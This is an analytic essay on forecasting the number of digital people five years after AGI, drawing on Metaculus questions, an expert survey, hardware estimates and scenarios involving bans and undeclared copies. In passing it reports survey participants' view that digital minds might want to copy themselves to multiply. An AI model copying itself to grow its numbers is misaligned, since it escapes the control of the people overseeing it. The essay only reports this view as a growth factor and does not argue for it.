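In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 838 US adults about "AI systems with subjective experience". In both groups, more people supported than opposed welfare protections for such systems, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. Both groups were divided on whether anyone should create such systems. Most people in each group wanted AI developers to introduce safeguards now.

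Caviola and Saad asked experts to forecast public opinion ten years after the first digital mind. The median forecasts were that, in countries with digital minds, 60% of citizens would believe that digital minds exist, 50% would want basic protection from harm for them, and 30% would want them to have civil rights such as self-ownership. The experts gave a 37.5% chance that digital mind rights would be among the five most contentious issues in US politics.

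Digital minds may campaign for themselves. The experts gave a median probability of 70% that at least 10,000 of them would consistently and proactively claim civil rights within those ten years, and 80% that they would claim legal protection. Unlike animals, they could argue for themselves in fluent English. But companies could train them not to make such claims, and people who depended on their work would have an economic reason to ignore them.

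The Metaculus count might come only a year or two after the first digital person, when much of the shift in opinion that the experts predict may not have happened yet. Most of the laws in force then might predate the first digital person, like those in Idaho and Tennessee.

People often don't change their behavior even when they strongly support a cause. Many who condemn factory farming, for example, still buy its products. Rights that make digital workers expensive might face similar resistance. Protections that cost owners little, such as a rule against deliberate torture, would be easier to pass.

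### Putting permission into a forecast

One way to include the law in a forecast is to estimate the population without legal limits, then adjust it for a cap, a delay or a prohibition. Under a prohibition, the remaining population depends on leakage, meaning digital people in permissive countries and undeclared ones in countries with a ban:

**population under a ban = unrestricted population × (P + U × (1 − P))**

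P is the share of the unrestricted population that would be in permissive countries, and U is the share of the rest that owners would run undeclared despite the ban.

Suppose a forecaster expects ten million digital people five years after AGI if no law interferes. She thinks that under a ban, permissive countries would still host 5% of that number and 1% of the rest would exist undeclared, for a total of 500,000 + 95,000 = 595,000. If the law instead caused a two-year delay, and the population would otherwise triple each year, there would be one ninth as many digital people, or about 1.1 million.

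| Legal outcome | Probability | Digital people |
|---|---|---|
| No effective limit | 40% | 10 million |
| Worldwide cap of 3 million | 20% | 3 million |
| Two-year delay | 20% | 1.1 million |
| Prohibition with leakage | 20% | 595,000 |

Her expected number is 4.9 million and her median is 3 million. The probabilities are illustrative, but in this example they affect the expected number more than the exact leakage does. If owners ran 20% of the banned population undeclared instead of 1%, the expected number would rise only to 5.3 million. If the chance of prohibition were 60% and the chance of no limit were zero, the expected number would fall to 1.2 million.

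The Metaculus question requires another adjustment because it assumes that digital people exist. Suppose half of all prohibitions would prevent any digital people from existing. Those cases make up 10% of the total and don't count towards the conditional forecast. The expected number of digital people across the remaining 90% is 5.4 million.

Leakage depends on which countries take part. Experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected digital minds to be produced mostly in a few powerful countries, especially the United States and China, so an agreement between those two could cover most of the hardware. A ban in one US state would achieve very little, because companies could rent chips in another. If a ban made digital people scarce, companies in permissive countries might run more of them than they otherwise would, in which case 5% would be too low.

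The evidence so far suggests that governments are much more likely to deny digital people personhood than to ban their creation. Four US states have passed laws denying personhood, which cost companies nothing, whereas a ban would stop them from selling products. But a widely reported case of machine suffering could quickly make a ban more likely, given how many people already say they would support one. Denying personhood doesn't by itself justify lowering the estimate, and might justify raising it if digital people become cheaper to own.

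A forecaster should apply her probabilities of legal and social permission only once. If she has already lowered the allocation share because she expects governments to restrict digital people, lowering her forecast again for prohibition would count the same laws twice.

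## What forecasters and surveyed experts say

The two main sources of direct forecasts seem to disagree by a factor of more than 2,500. The median Metaculus forecast is about 375,000 digital people five years after AGI. In Caviola and Saad's survey of experts, the median estimate was that digital minds would match the welfare capacity of a billion humans five years after the first digital mind.

### The Metaculus population question

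By July 2025, 35 people had answered Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, if there are digital people* (2024). The middle half of their combined forecast ran from 659 digital people to 377 million, and they gave a 3.2% chance of there being more than 10¹⁶, the top of the scale.

Metaculus's median forecast has changed a lot, and it comes from few forecasters. In December 2024, 22 forecasters had a median of about 67,000, with the middle half ranging from 78 digital people to 42 million. In January 2025, there were 25 forecasters and the median was about 800,000. It then fell by half as ten more people joined. In November 2025, the page for will_aldred's uploading question still listed the July figures. The forecast for uploading itself has since risen from 1% to 4.5%, so the population figure may be out of date.

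It is unclear whether artificial minds count as digital people. Karnofsky uses the term to include minds that were never human, and the announcement of the series, *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, mentions the danger of a "race-to-the-bottom digital minds takeoff". But another question in the series refers to "digital humans", which sounds more like uploads. Someone thinking of uploads might reasonably answer 500, while someone who includes conscious AI systems might answer 500 million.

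### Why the spread is so wide

The top of the middle half of the combined forecast is about 570,000 times the bottom. Each forecaster on Metaculus assigns probabilities to a range of possible numbers, and the site averages these forecasts. The combined range therefore reflects both each forecaster's uncertainty and the disagreement among forecasters. If half the forecasters were confident of about 500 uploads in a few laboratories and the other half were confident of about 400 million AI persons, the combined median would fall between the two, at a number none of them considered likely.

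Processing power explains little of this range. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per person, 375,000 digital people would need about 375,000 H100 chips, fewer than Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was using to run its models in 2025. Even 377 million would need only 5% of the hardware in Shiller's moderate scenario for 2035. Memory could be a tighter limit for uploads. Apart from that, the forecasters probably disagree about what counts as a digital person, how much time will pass between the first one and the count, and whether anyone will want many of them.

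The 3.2% chance of more than 10¹⁶ people is harder to defend. Even if each person needed no more computing power than the small language model Llama-2 7B, 10¹⁶ people would need about 500 times the hardware in Shiller's most optimistic scenario for 2035. Some forecasters may simply have drawn a very wide curve that extended past the end of the scale. An average calculated from this question is unusable because this small probability determines it. A 3.2% chance of at least 10¹⁶ people adds at least 320 trillion to the expected number, which is more than 800 million times the median.

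The median is less sensitive to extreme answers, but it is still imprecise. In December 2024, the median was 67,000 and the 75th percentile was 42 million. Only about a tenth of the probability lay between 67,000 and 800,000, so a few new forecasters who expected large numbers could account for most of the jump in January. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight.

If the 35 forecasters' best guesses were scattered as widely as their combined forecast, the 95% margin of error on their median would be a factor of about 60 in either direction, from roughly 6,000 to 22 million. The guesses are probably less scattered than that, because part of the combined forecast's range comes from each person's own uncertainty. If they were half as scattered on a logarithmic scale, the margin would be a factor of about eight. Both calculations treat the forecasters as a random sample, but they are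 volunteers who found the question interesting.

Answers to an older Metaculus question suggest that many forecasters may not be working from a detailed model. *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019) concerns the number of humans uploaded in any five-year period. Its 51 forecasters gave a median of 177,000, with the middle half of forecasts between 852 and 31 million. These figures are close to those for the population question, even though that question counts copies as well as originals and covers only the first five years after AGI. People who have to guess a large, unfamiliar number may give much the same range of answers whatever the details. The median on the older question was also unstable, falling to 74,900 by October 2025.

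### A cross-check from world GDP

Two other questions in the series appear to offer an independent estimate of the number of digital people. In 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a median forecast of $25,700 for world GDP per head five years after AGI, counting only biological humans, and $23,800 counting digital humans too. Their median forecast for the biological population was 8.79 billion.

If both GDP figures describe the same economy, its total output is $25,700 × 8.79 billion, or about $226 trillion. Dividing that by $23,800 gives a total of 9.49 billion people. Subtracting the 8.79 billion biological humans leaves about 700 million digital people, nearly 1,900 times the direct median.

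This calculation is unsound. Eighteen people answered one GDP question and 17 answered the other, and they may not be the same people. The 8% gap between the medians is small compared with their uncertainty, since the middle half for biological humans alone runs from $19,000 to $36,200. The same arithmetic would give 1.1 billion digital people if the median that includes digital humans were $1,000 lower, and minus 360 million if it were $3,000 higher.

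Changes of that size do happen. When Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be world GDP per capita* (2024) had 14 forecasters, their median forecast of GDP per capita, counting digital humans, was $31,400. Combining that figure with the 2026 medians for the other two questions gives an estimate of minus 1.6 billion digital people.

The method would fail even if one careful person answered every question. Suppose she thinks three futures are equally likely, each with 8.79 billion biological humans.

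| Future | Digital people | GDP per biological human | GDP per head, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | None | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Moderate | None | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Rich | 26.4 billion | $100,000 | $25,000 |

Her median forecast of GDP per person is $26,000 for biological humans and $25,000 for everyone. The ratio of these medians implies about 350 million digital people. But her median for the digital population is zero, her average is 8.8 billion, and she thinks 350 million is impossible. The two GDP medians come from different possible futures, so their ratio is almost useless for estimating how many digital people she expects.

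The GDP questions also don't ask forecasters to assume that digital people exist. If most forecasters think there will probably be none, the two medians should be almost identical, and the 8% gap may only be due to chance differences between two small groups.

### How fast the surveyed experts expect digital minds to multiply

The table gives the answers to Caviola and Saad's growth question, in years after the first digital mind. Participants could also answer "never", which is counted as 10,000 years in the medians and left out of the means. The last column is calculated from the medians.

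| Humans matched | Median | Mean | Yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years | – |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years | 1,000-fold |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years | 10-fold |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years | 4-fold |

The means are much longer because a few participants expected growth to take centuries or millennia. In a group of 50, one answer of 5,000 years adds 100 years to the mean. The means are therefore a poor guide to when a typical participant expected each threshold, but they show that some participants thought rapid growth very unlikely.

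The slowing growth in the last column would make sense if early copies ran on existing chips and later ones had to wait for new chips. But each median comes from the whole group, so the four together may not match any one participant's forecast.

Participants cited compute overhang as one of the main reasons to expect fast growth. One comparison was with ChatGPT, which reaches hundreds of millions of users as soon as OpenAI releases a new model. If a widely used AI system turned out to be a digital mind, the total might pass the equivalent of a thousand humans on its first day. Other participants said that digital minds might want to copy themselves, that AGI could speed up chip production, and that preventing growth would take more international coordination than is likely to arrive in time.

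The argument that computing could support a trillion digital minds is weaker. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, they would need 10²⁷ FLOP/s. The case for reaching that figure early relies on trends in AI training, where the computing used grows 4.6-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient. But the world's stock of AI chips limits how many minds can run at once, and it has grown only about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued from mid-2026, the stock would reach 10²⁷ FLOP/s in late 2037. Sustaining it would require yearly AI investment to exceed today's entire world output by about 2034, assuming each dollar bought 30% more computing every year. More efficient software or an industrial explosion could make up part of the difference.

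Those who expected slower growth doubted that anyone would want many conscious systems if unconscious ones did the same work. Digital minds might be useful mainly in robots, in which case robot production would limit how fast their numbers grew. Developers might keep the first digital minds in-house to study them. Some participants thought energy could become a limit around 2030, or that governments would ban digital minds or restrict how quickly companies could produce them. Digital minds might also remain laboratory curiosities, as Dolly the sheep did.

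A single participant could hold both views. Suppose people create a million digital minds within five years without thinking much about it. They might then realise what they have done and stop, so that the total takes hundreds of years to reach a billion. If the digital minds want to reproduce instead, the total could pass a billion within another couple of years. A catastrophe could also destroy the infrastructure they run on. Several participants said they found it hard to summarise all three possibilities in one median, and one wrote, "After the first five years, I find it near impossible to put numbers".

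Assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040 makes fast growth more likely, as one participant noticed. The median probability that any digital mind would exist by then was only 40%. If digital minds arrive that early, they are presumably easy to make or a side effect of ordinary AI progress, and whatever produced the first will soon produce many more. If the first one took until 2080 and required a brain scan, digital minds might multiply much more slowly.

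### Why the two sources differ

The different starting dates could account for the entire gap. On the survey's medians, digital minds would pass 375,000 human equivalents a little under two years after the first one. If the first digital mind appeared about three years after AGI, the survey and Metaculus medians would match five years after AGI. If it appeared four years after AGI, the survey would imply about a thousand human equivalents at the five-year mark, far below the Metaculus median.

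However, the survey's own dates make such a long delay look less likely. The median probability that digital minds would exist was 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, which suggests about 30% by 2035. So if digital minds exist in 2035, there is roughly a two-thirds chance that they already existed in 2030. With AGI in 2030, they would have had five years to multiply, and the survey's median would be a billion. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it suggests that timing explains only part of the difference.

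Different definitions of a digital person probably explain much of the remaining difference between the medians. If most Metaculus forecasters had uploads in mind, they were imagining a population that begins with a few scanned brains, while the survey participants had to imagine a machine-learning system, which a company could run on all its chips from the start. Both medians could then be right, because they would describe different populations.

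The difference between counting welfare capacity and counting minds may matter less, since the median participant expected only 10% of total welfare to come from minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. In a later commentary on the results, Caviola and Saad argue instead that if digital minds exist, some will probably have such capacities, and they think these minds will account for most expected digital welfare. If they are right, the number of digital minds could be thousands of times lower than the survey's totals suggest.

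One participant expected minds below the survey's welfare threshold to appear earlier and to become so numerous that their total capacity would be comparable to humanity's within a year or two. Counting these minds as digital people would therefore raise the expected population above what the survey's medians imply.

### Who answered, and whether they are likely to be right

People who think digital minds are implausible rarely volunteer for a long survey about them. Most participants in Caviola and Saad's survey reported some connection to effective altruism, LessWrong or AI safety, communities that take the idea seriously. Caviola and Saad note that this could reflect an echo chamber, but that studying the arguments may also make people more concerned.

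The answers differed sharply by profession. The median probability of digital minds by 2040 was about 50% among digital minds researchers and AI experts, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters. Only seven forecasters took part, so one or two more could easily have changed their median. Still, a survey with more forecasters and fewer digital minds researchers would probably have produced a lower overall figure. Forecasters who doubt that digital minds will arrive soon might still expect them to multiply quickly once they exist.

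Participants also predicted how others in their professional group would answer two of the questions, and the most accurate quarter expected digital minds to reach the four thresholds sooner, with medians of 0, 1, 2 and 9 years. But the links between accuracy and the four thresholds were among about 50 that Caviola and Saad tested, and none remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Some participants might also have predicted well simply because they knew who was likely to take the survey.

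Metaculus is not a fully independent check on the survey. Its question series was announced on the EA Forum and partly inspired by a debate there, so it probably attracted some of the same kind of people as the survey. Will Aldred, who wrote the uploading question, also took part in the survey. Agreement between the two sources would be weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated groups.

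Forecasters can be accurate about AI over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines forecasts of scores on tests related to AI research. For a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, the median forecast was 1.1 and the actual score was 1.13. On a test of fixing software bugs, forecasters expected 88% and the best system reached 80.9%. But these forecasters knew the current scores and recent trends, and they learned the results within about a year. People forecasting the number of digital people have no current number to start from, or even an agreed way to count them.

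Forecasters who do well on short-term questions may not do as well on long-term ones. Metaculus acknowledges that its community has less of a track record over longer periods, and the announcement of the series cites an argument that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

Forecasts on the population question may never be scored for accuracy. The question is due to be settled on 1 January 2036, which is too early if AGI arrives after the end of 2030. If there are no digital people by the deadline, the condition fails and Metaculus would presumably cancel the question. The series also offers no prize money, so forecasters can expect much the same reward for a careful estimate as for a quick guess.

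## Combining the assumptions into one estimate

Shiller calculates his hardware-based results by putting a hardware stock, an allocation share and a compute benchmark into the basic formula. In his moderate scenario, the world's AI chips have a combined speed of 7.45 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s in 2035, which is five years after AGI if AGI arrives in 2030. If 0.1% of that runs digital minds, they share 7.45 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Dividing this by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the benchmark for a human brain, gives about 7 million minds, while dividing it by 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, the benchmark for the small language model Llama-2 7B, gives about 5 billion.

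The table shows the results for 2035 in all five of Shiller's hardware scenarios, with the share still at 0.1%.

| Hardware scenario | Minds, human brain benchmark | Minds, Llama-2 7B benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | 101,000 | 72 million |
| Rather conservative | 825,000 | 589 million |
| Moderate | 7.5 million | 5.3 billion |
| Rather optimistic | 19 million | 14 billion |
| Highly optimistic | 27 million | 20 billion |

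In 2035, the choice of benchmark matters more than the choice of hardware scenario, because the largest number in the brain column is smaller than the smallest number in the other column. By 2050, the hardware scenario matters more, because the scenarios differ by a factor of about 30,000 while the benchmarks still differ by a factor of 714.

Shiller's main summary table lists the hardware results alongside his demand estimates, but it uses only the small model. With a share of 0.01%, it gives 532 million minds in 2035. Using the brain benchmark instead would reduce that to 745,000. Both figures count minds running at the same time, so the number of virtual friends with a name and a memory file could be many times higher.

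### An illustrative probability estimate

A forecaster can give each input a range instead of a single value. The following example illustrates the method and is not a forecast. It takes the stock range from Shiller's lowest and highest scenarios for 2035, the share range from his widest limits, and the benchmark range from the small model and the human brain. It treats each as a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the true value is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. It also assumes that the inputs are independent and lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve).

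The median of a lognormal range is its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of the product of its two ends. For the stock, that is √(10²³ × 2.7 × 10²⁵), or about 1.64 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. The median share is 0.1% and the median benchmark is 3.74 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Putting the three medians into the formula gives 1.64 × 10²⁴ × 0.001 ÷ (3.74 × 10¹³), or about 44 million digital people.

The width of each range, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of its high end to its low end. If the inputs are independent, the width of the combined range is the square root of the sum of their squared widths.

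| Quantity | 90% range | Median | Width (orders of magnitude) | Width squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware stock (FLOP/s) | 10²³ to 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.43 | 5.9 | 20% |
| Allocation share | 0.001% to 10% | 0.1% | 4.00 | 16.0 | 53% |
| Compute benchmark (FLOP/s) | 1.4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | 3.7 × 10¹³ | 2.85 | 8.1 | 27% |
| Digital people | 80,000 to 24 billion | 44 million | 5.48 | 30.1 | 100% |

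The population therefore has a 90% range of about 5.5 orders of magnitude. Combining the ends of the input ranges would give a much wider range, from 1,000 digital people (with the least hardware, the smallest share and the most demanding benchmark) to 1.9 trillion (with the opposite values). But if the inputs are independent, the chance that all three fall beyond the ends that favour a small population is only 1 in 8,000, and the chance is the same for a large population.

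### Which input matters most

The allocation share accounts for just over half of the variance. Knowing the true share would shrink the 90% range from 5.5 orders of magnitude to 3.7. Knowing the true benchmark would shrink it to 4.7, and knowing the true hardware stock would shrink it to 4.9. Chip production is the easiest of the three to forecast, but better forecasts of it would help little.

These percentages depend on how wide the chosen ranges are. Shiller thinks a share between 0.001% and 0.1% is most likely. If that were the 90% range, the median population would fall to 4.4 million, and the benchmark would become the largest source of uncertainty, accounting for 45% of the variance compared with 22% for the share.

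The benchmark range also leaves out most of the higher estimates for uploads. Extending it to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the figure for simulating every spike in a brain, would lower the median to 1.4 million and raise the benchmark's share of the variance to 61%. A forecaster who is unsure whether "digital people" means uploads or AI systems would probably do better to make two estimates, because a single wide range puts much of the probability on intermediate benchmarks that suit neither.

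The low end of the stock range looks too cautious. AI 2027's compute forecast projects 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027, which is already 10²³ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Even if AI investment never rose above its 2026 level, the stock would reach about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP/s by 2030. Using that figure as the low end would raise the median population to 75 million, but the 90% range would still span 5.3 orders of magnitude.

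### Why the mean is so much larger than the median

The mean of this distribution is about 69 billion digital people, nearly 1,600 times the median and well above the top of the 90% range. The chance that the population exceeds this mean is less than 3%.

The reason is that equal steps on a logarithmic scale are very unequal in numbers of people. Nine-tenths of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so a range 5.48 orders of magnitude wide has a standard deviation of 5.48 ÷ 3.29, or 1.67. One standard deviation therefore multiplies or divides the population by about 46. A step down from the median, to just under a million, loses 43 million people. An equally likely step up, to 2 billion, adds almost 2 billion. Larger steps are less likely, but for a while the number of people grows faster than the probability shrinks. The general rule for a lognormal distribution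 is:

**mean = median × 10^(1.15 × variance)**

The variance is 1.67², or about 2.78, and 10^(1.15 × 2.78) is about 1,600. Because the variance is in the exponent, modest changes to the ranges can greatly change the mean. Replacing Shiller's full range for the share with the range he considers most likely lowers the median tenfold and the mean 190-fold, to about 370 million.

More than 98% of the mean comes from the top 5% of outcomes. Half of it comes from populations above about 110 trillion, which have a probability of roughly 1 in 16,000. If every AI chip in Shiller's highly optimistic scenario ran nothing but copies of the small model at full speed, the population would be only about 19 trillion. Half of the mean therefore depends on outcomes beyond anything in his projections.

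Some of those outcomes are impossible, because a lognormal distribution has no upper limit and this one gives a 0.7% chance that digital people use more than 100% of the world's AI hardware. Capping the share at 100% halves the mean, to about 35 billion, but does not change the median.

The shape of the curve matters even more than the cap. If the three ranges are absolute limits and every value within them is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the median is still 44 million, but the mean drops to 5.7 billion. The evidence doesn't favour either shape, because nobody has tried to estimate how likely values outside the ranges are. Someone who uses the mean to decide how much to spend on preparing for digital people is relying almost entirely on those values.

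### Allowing for no digital people at all

A lognormal distribution never reaches zero, so the example above assumes that digital people exist. An unconditional estimate needs a separate probability that they do. The medians in Caviola and Saad's survey suggest about 30% by 2035. That leaves a 70% chance of no digital people, so the median is zero. The mean falls to 30% of 69 billion, or about 21 billion.

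| Chance that digital people exist | Unconditional median | Unconditional mean |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 21 billion |
| 51% | 16,000 | 35 billion |
| 60% | 1.1 million | 42 billion |
| 90% | 26 million | 62 billion |
| 100% | 44 million | 69 billion |

Raising the chance that machines can be conscious from 30% to 60% doubles the mean number of digital people but moves the median from zero to about a million. Two forecasters who differ modestly on that chance could therefore publish very different medians. Forecasters can avoid this by reporting two figures separately: the probability that there will be no digital people, and the median number if there are any.

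A figure of 30% may be too low for a forecast that assumes AGI in 2030. The survey participants gave a median chance of 27.5% that digital minds would arrive before AGI, in which case they would already exist by 2030. The forecast would also include the chance that they first arrive in the next five years, when AGI could help to build them. Participants also lowered their estimates to allow for a catastrophe that prevents digital minds from ever existing, by far the most common barrier they mentioned. The Metaculus question assumes that AGI has not caused human extinction, which removes part of that risk.

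However, the participants behind the 27.5% median were divided. The largest group thought it very unlikely that digital minds would come first, while another group gave estimates around 50%. Shiller's definition also doesn't require digital minds to be conscious, so the chance that some exist in 2035 by his definition is presumably much higher than 30%.

### When the inputs affect each other

Treating the inputs as independent is convenient but probably wrong. If running a digital person becomes cheaper, people will want more of them. How many more depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. With an elasticity of exactly one, halving the computing each mind needs doubles the number of minds, so their total share of hardware stays the same. Treating the inputs as independent amounts to assuming this elasticity.

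The only direct evidence is about ordinary language models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate a short-run elasticity just above one and conclude that there is limited scope for a Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of a resource in total. If the elasticity for digital people were 1.1, moving from the brain benchmark to the small model, which needs a 714th of the computing, would roughly double the share of hardware that digital people use. Including this effect in the example widens the 90% range only from 5.5 to 5.6 orders of magnitude.

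But the estimate is preliminary, and this year's token purchases may be a poor guide to demand over a decade. Businesses take time to reorganise around something cheap, which would make the long-run elasticity higher. Demand for virtual friends might be much less elastic, because people have limited time for friendship at any price. If demand were completely fixed, a cheaper benchmark wouldn't add any digital people.

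Hardware and demand may also rise together. Shiller expects that as customers want more digital minds, companies will spend more on processors and give digital minds a larger share of them. Digital people might even design chips and run factories. This feedback has limits within five years, since Epoch AI thinks a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes. AGI systems that aren't persons could also do the design and factory work, in which case the amount of hardware would grow without any digital people.

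Prohibition works in the opposite direction, because a larger population is more likely to provoke it. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants suggested that humans may refuse to create a digital population whose moral weight exceeds their own. Governments might also require monitoring that becomes more expensive as the population grows. In a simple model, governments prohibit digital people whenever their number would otherwise exceed one billion, which happens in 21% of cases. As in the earlier example of a ban, 5.95% of the unrestricted population remains through leakage.

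The table compares these possibilities. A correlation of 1 means that the logarithms of two inputs rise and fall together in exact proportion, and −1 means that one falls in exact proportion as the other rises.

| Assumption | Median | 90% range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs independent | 44 million | 80,000 to 24 billion | 69 billion |
| Cheaper minds use a larger share (correlation −0.5, elasticity about 1.7) | 44 million | 26,000 to 73 billion | 1.1 trillion |
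| Cheaper minds use a smaller share (correlation 0.5, elasticity about 0.3) | 44 million | 300,000 to 6.3 billion | 4.2 billion |
| More hardware goes with a larger share (correlation 0.5) | 44 million | 31,000 to 63 billion | 750 billion |
| Prohibition above one billion | 44 million | 80,000 to 1.4 billion | 4.2 billion |

The median is the same in every row, while the highest mean is about 270 times the lowest. These correlations can therefore mostly be ignored when estimating the median but not when estimating the mean, and forecasters have almost no data from which to estimate them.

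Prohibition lowers the mean as much as it does in the last row because larger populations are more likely to be banned. If the same 21% chance of prohibition applied regardless of population size, the mean would fall only to 56 billion, because most of the enormous populations would escape the ban. If governments instead capped the population at one billion and enforced the cap perfectly, the mean would be about 290 million, far lower than under a ban that fails to prevent a fixed percentage of a vast potential population.

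### Three consistent scenarios

A forecaster can describe a particular world and choose inputs that fit together, instead of drawing each input at random. The three scenarios below all use Shiller's moderate stock for 2035.

| | Uploads only | Person-like AI permitted | Prohibition with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware stock | 7.45 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s | 7.45 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s | 7.45 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s |
| Allocation share | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.00595% |
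| Compute benchmark | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 8.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 8.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s |
| Digital people running at once | 75 | 92 million | 5.5 million |

In the first scenario, AI systems do most of the world's work but none of them is a person. Someone uploads a human brain within five years of AGI, which Metaculus forecasters consider unlikely. Nobody needs uploads for their labour, so only research groups and wealthy sponsors pay for them. At 2026 prices, each upload would cost $22 million a year to run. If computing per dollar keeps improving by 30% a year, the annual cost would fall to about $2 million per upload by 2035, and running all 75 uploads would cost roughly $160 million a year.

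Reducing the computation each upload needs might not increase the number of digital people much. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per upload, the same share of hardware would have enough processing power for 74,500 people. But if chips still have about 100 gigabytes of fast memory for every 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that share holds only about 7,500 terabytes, enough to store the synapses of 7 to 75 people. Running more uploads would require using a larger share of the hardware or slower storage.

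The second scenario assumes that AI systems with the right design count as persons, that each needs as much computing as Llama-3 405B, and that the law lets companies sell them. The 0.1% share is compatible with Shiller's demand estimates, which have a median of 253 million digital minds in 2035, most of them companions and assistants. If each were active for only six hours a week, about 9 million would be running at any moment, and the 0.1% share would leave capacity for another 83 million who work around the clock. A share closer to 0.01% makes more sense for a forecaster who doubts that employers will want person-like workers. It gives about 9 million running at once, which could still mean 250 million companions in all if each is active six hours a week.

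The third scenario has the same technology and demand, but most governments prohibit digital people. Permissive countries still host 5% of the unrestricted number, and owners elsewhere secretly run 1% of the rest. The benchmark might also fall in this scenario, because a small model on a private server is easier to hide than a large one in a data centre. If the undeclared minds ran on Llama-2 7B instead, the same hardware could support about 51 million of them, raising the total to about 55 million. If systems that small are persons, a ban that pushed owners towards them could therefore leave more than half as many digital people as there would be without a ban.

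Even with the original benchmark, the prohibition scenario has about 73,000 times as many digital people as the world with only uploads. A large gap remains across all of Shiller's hardware projections for 2035, which give between 1 and 273 people in the first scenario, between 1.2 million and 337 million in the second, and between 74,000 and 20 million in the third.
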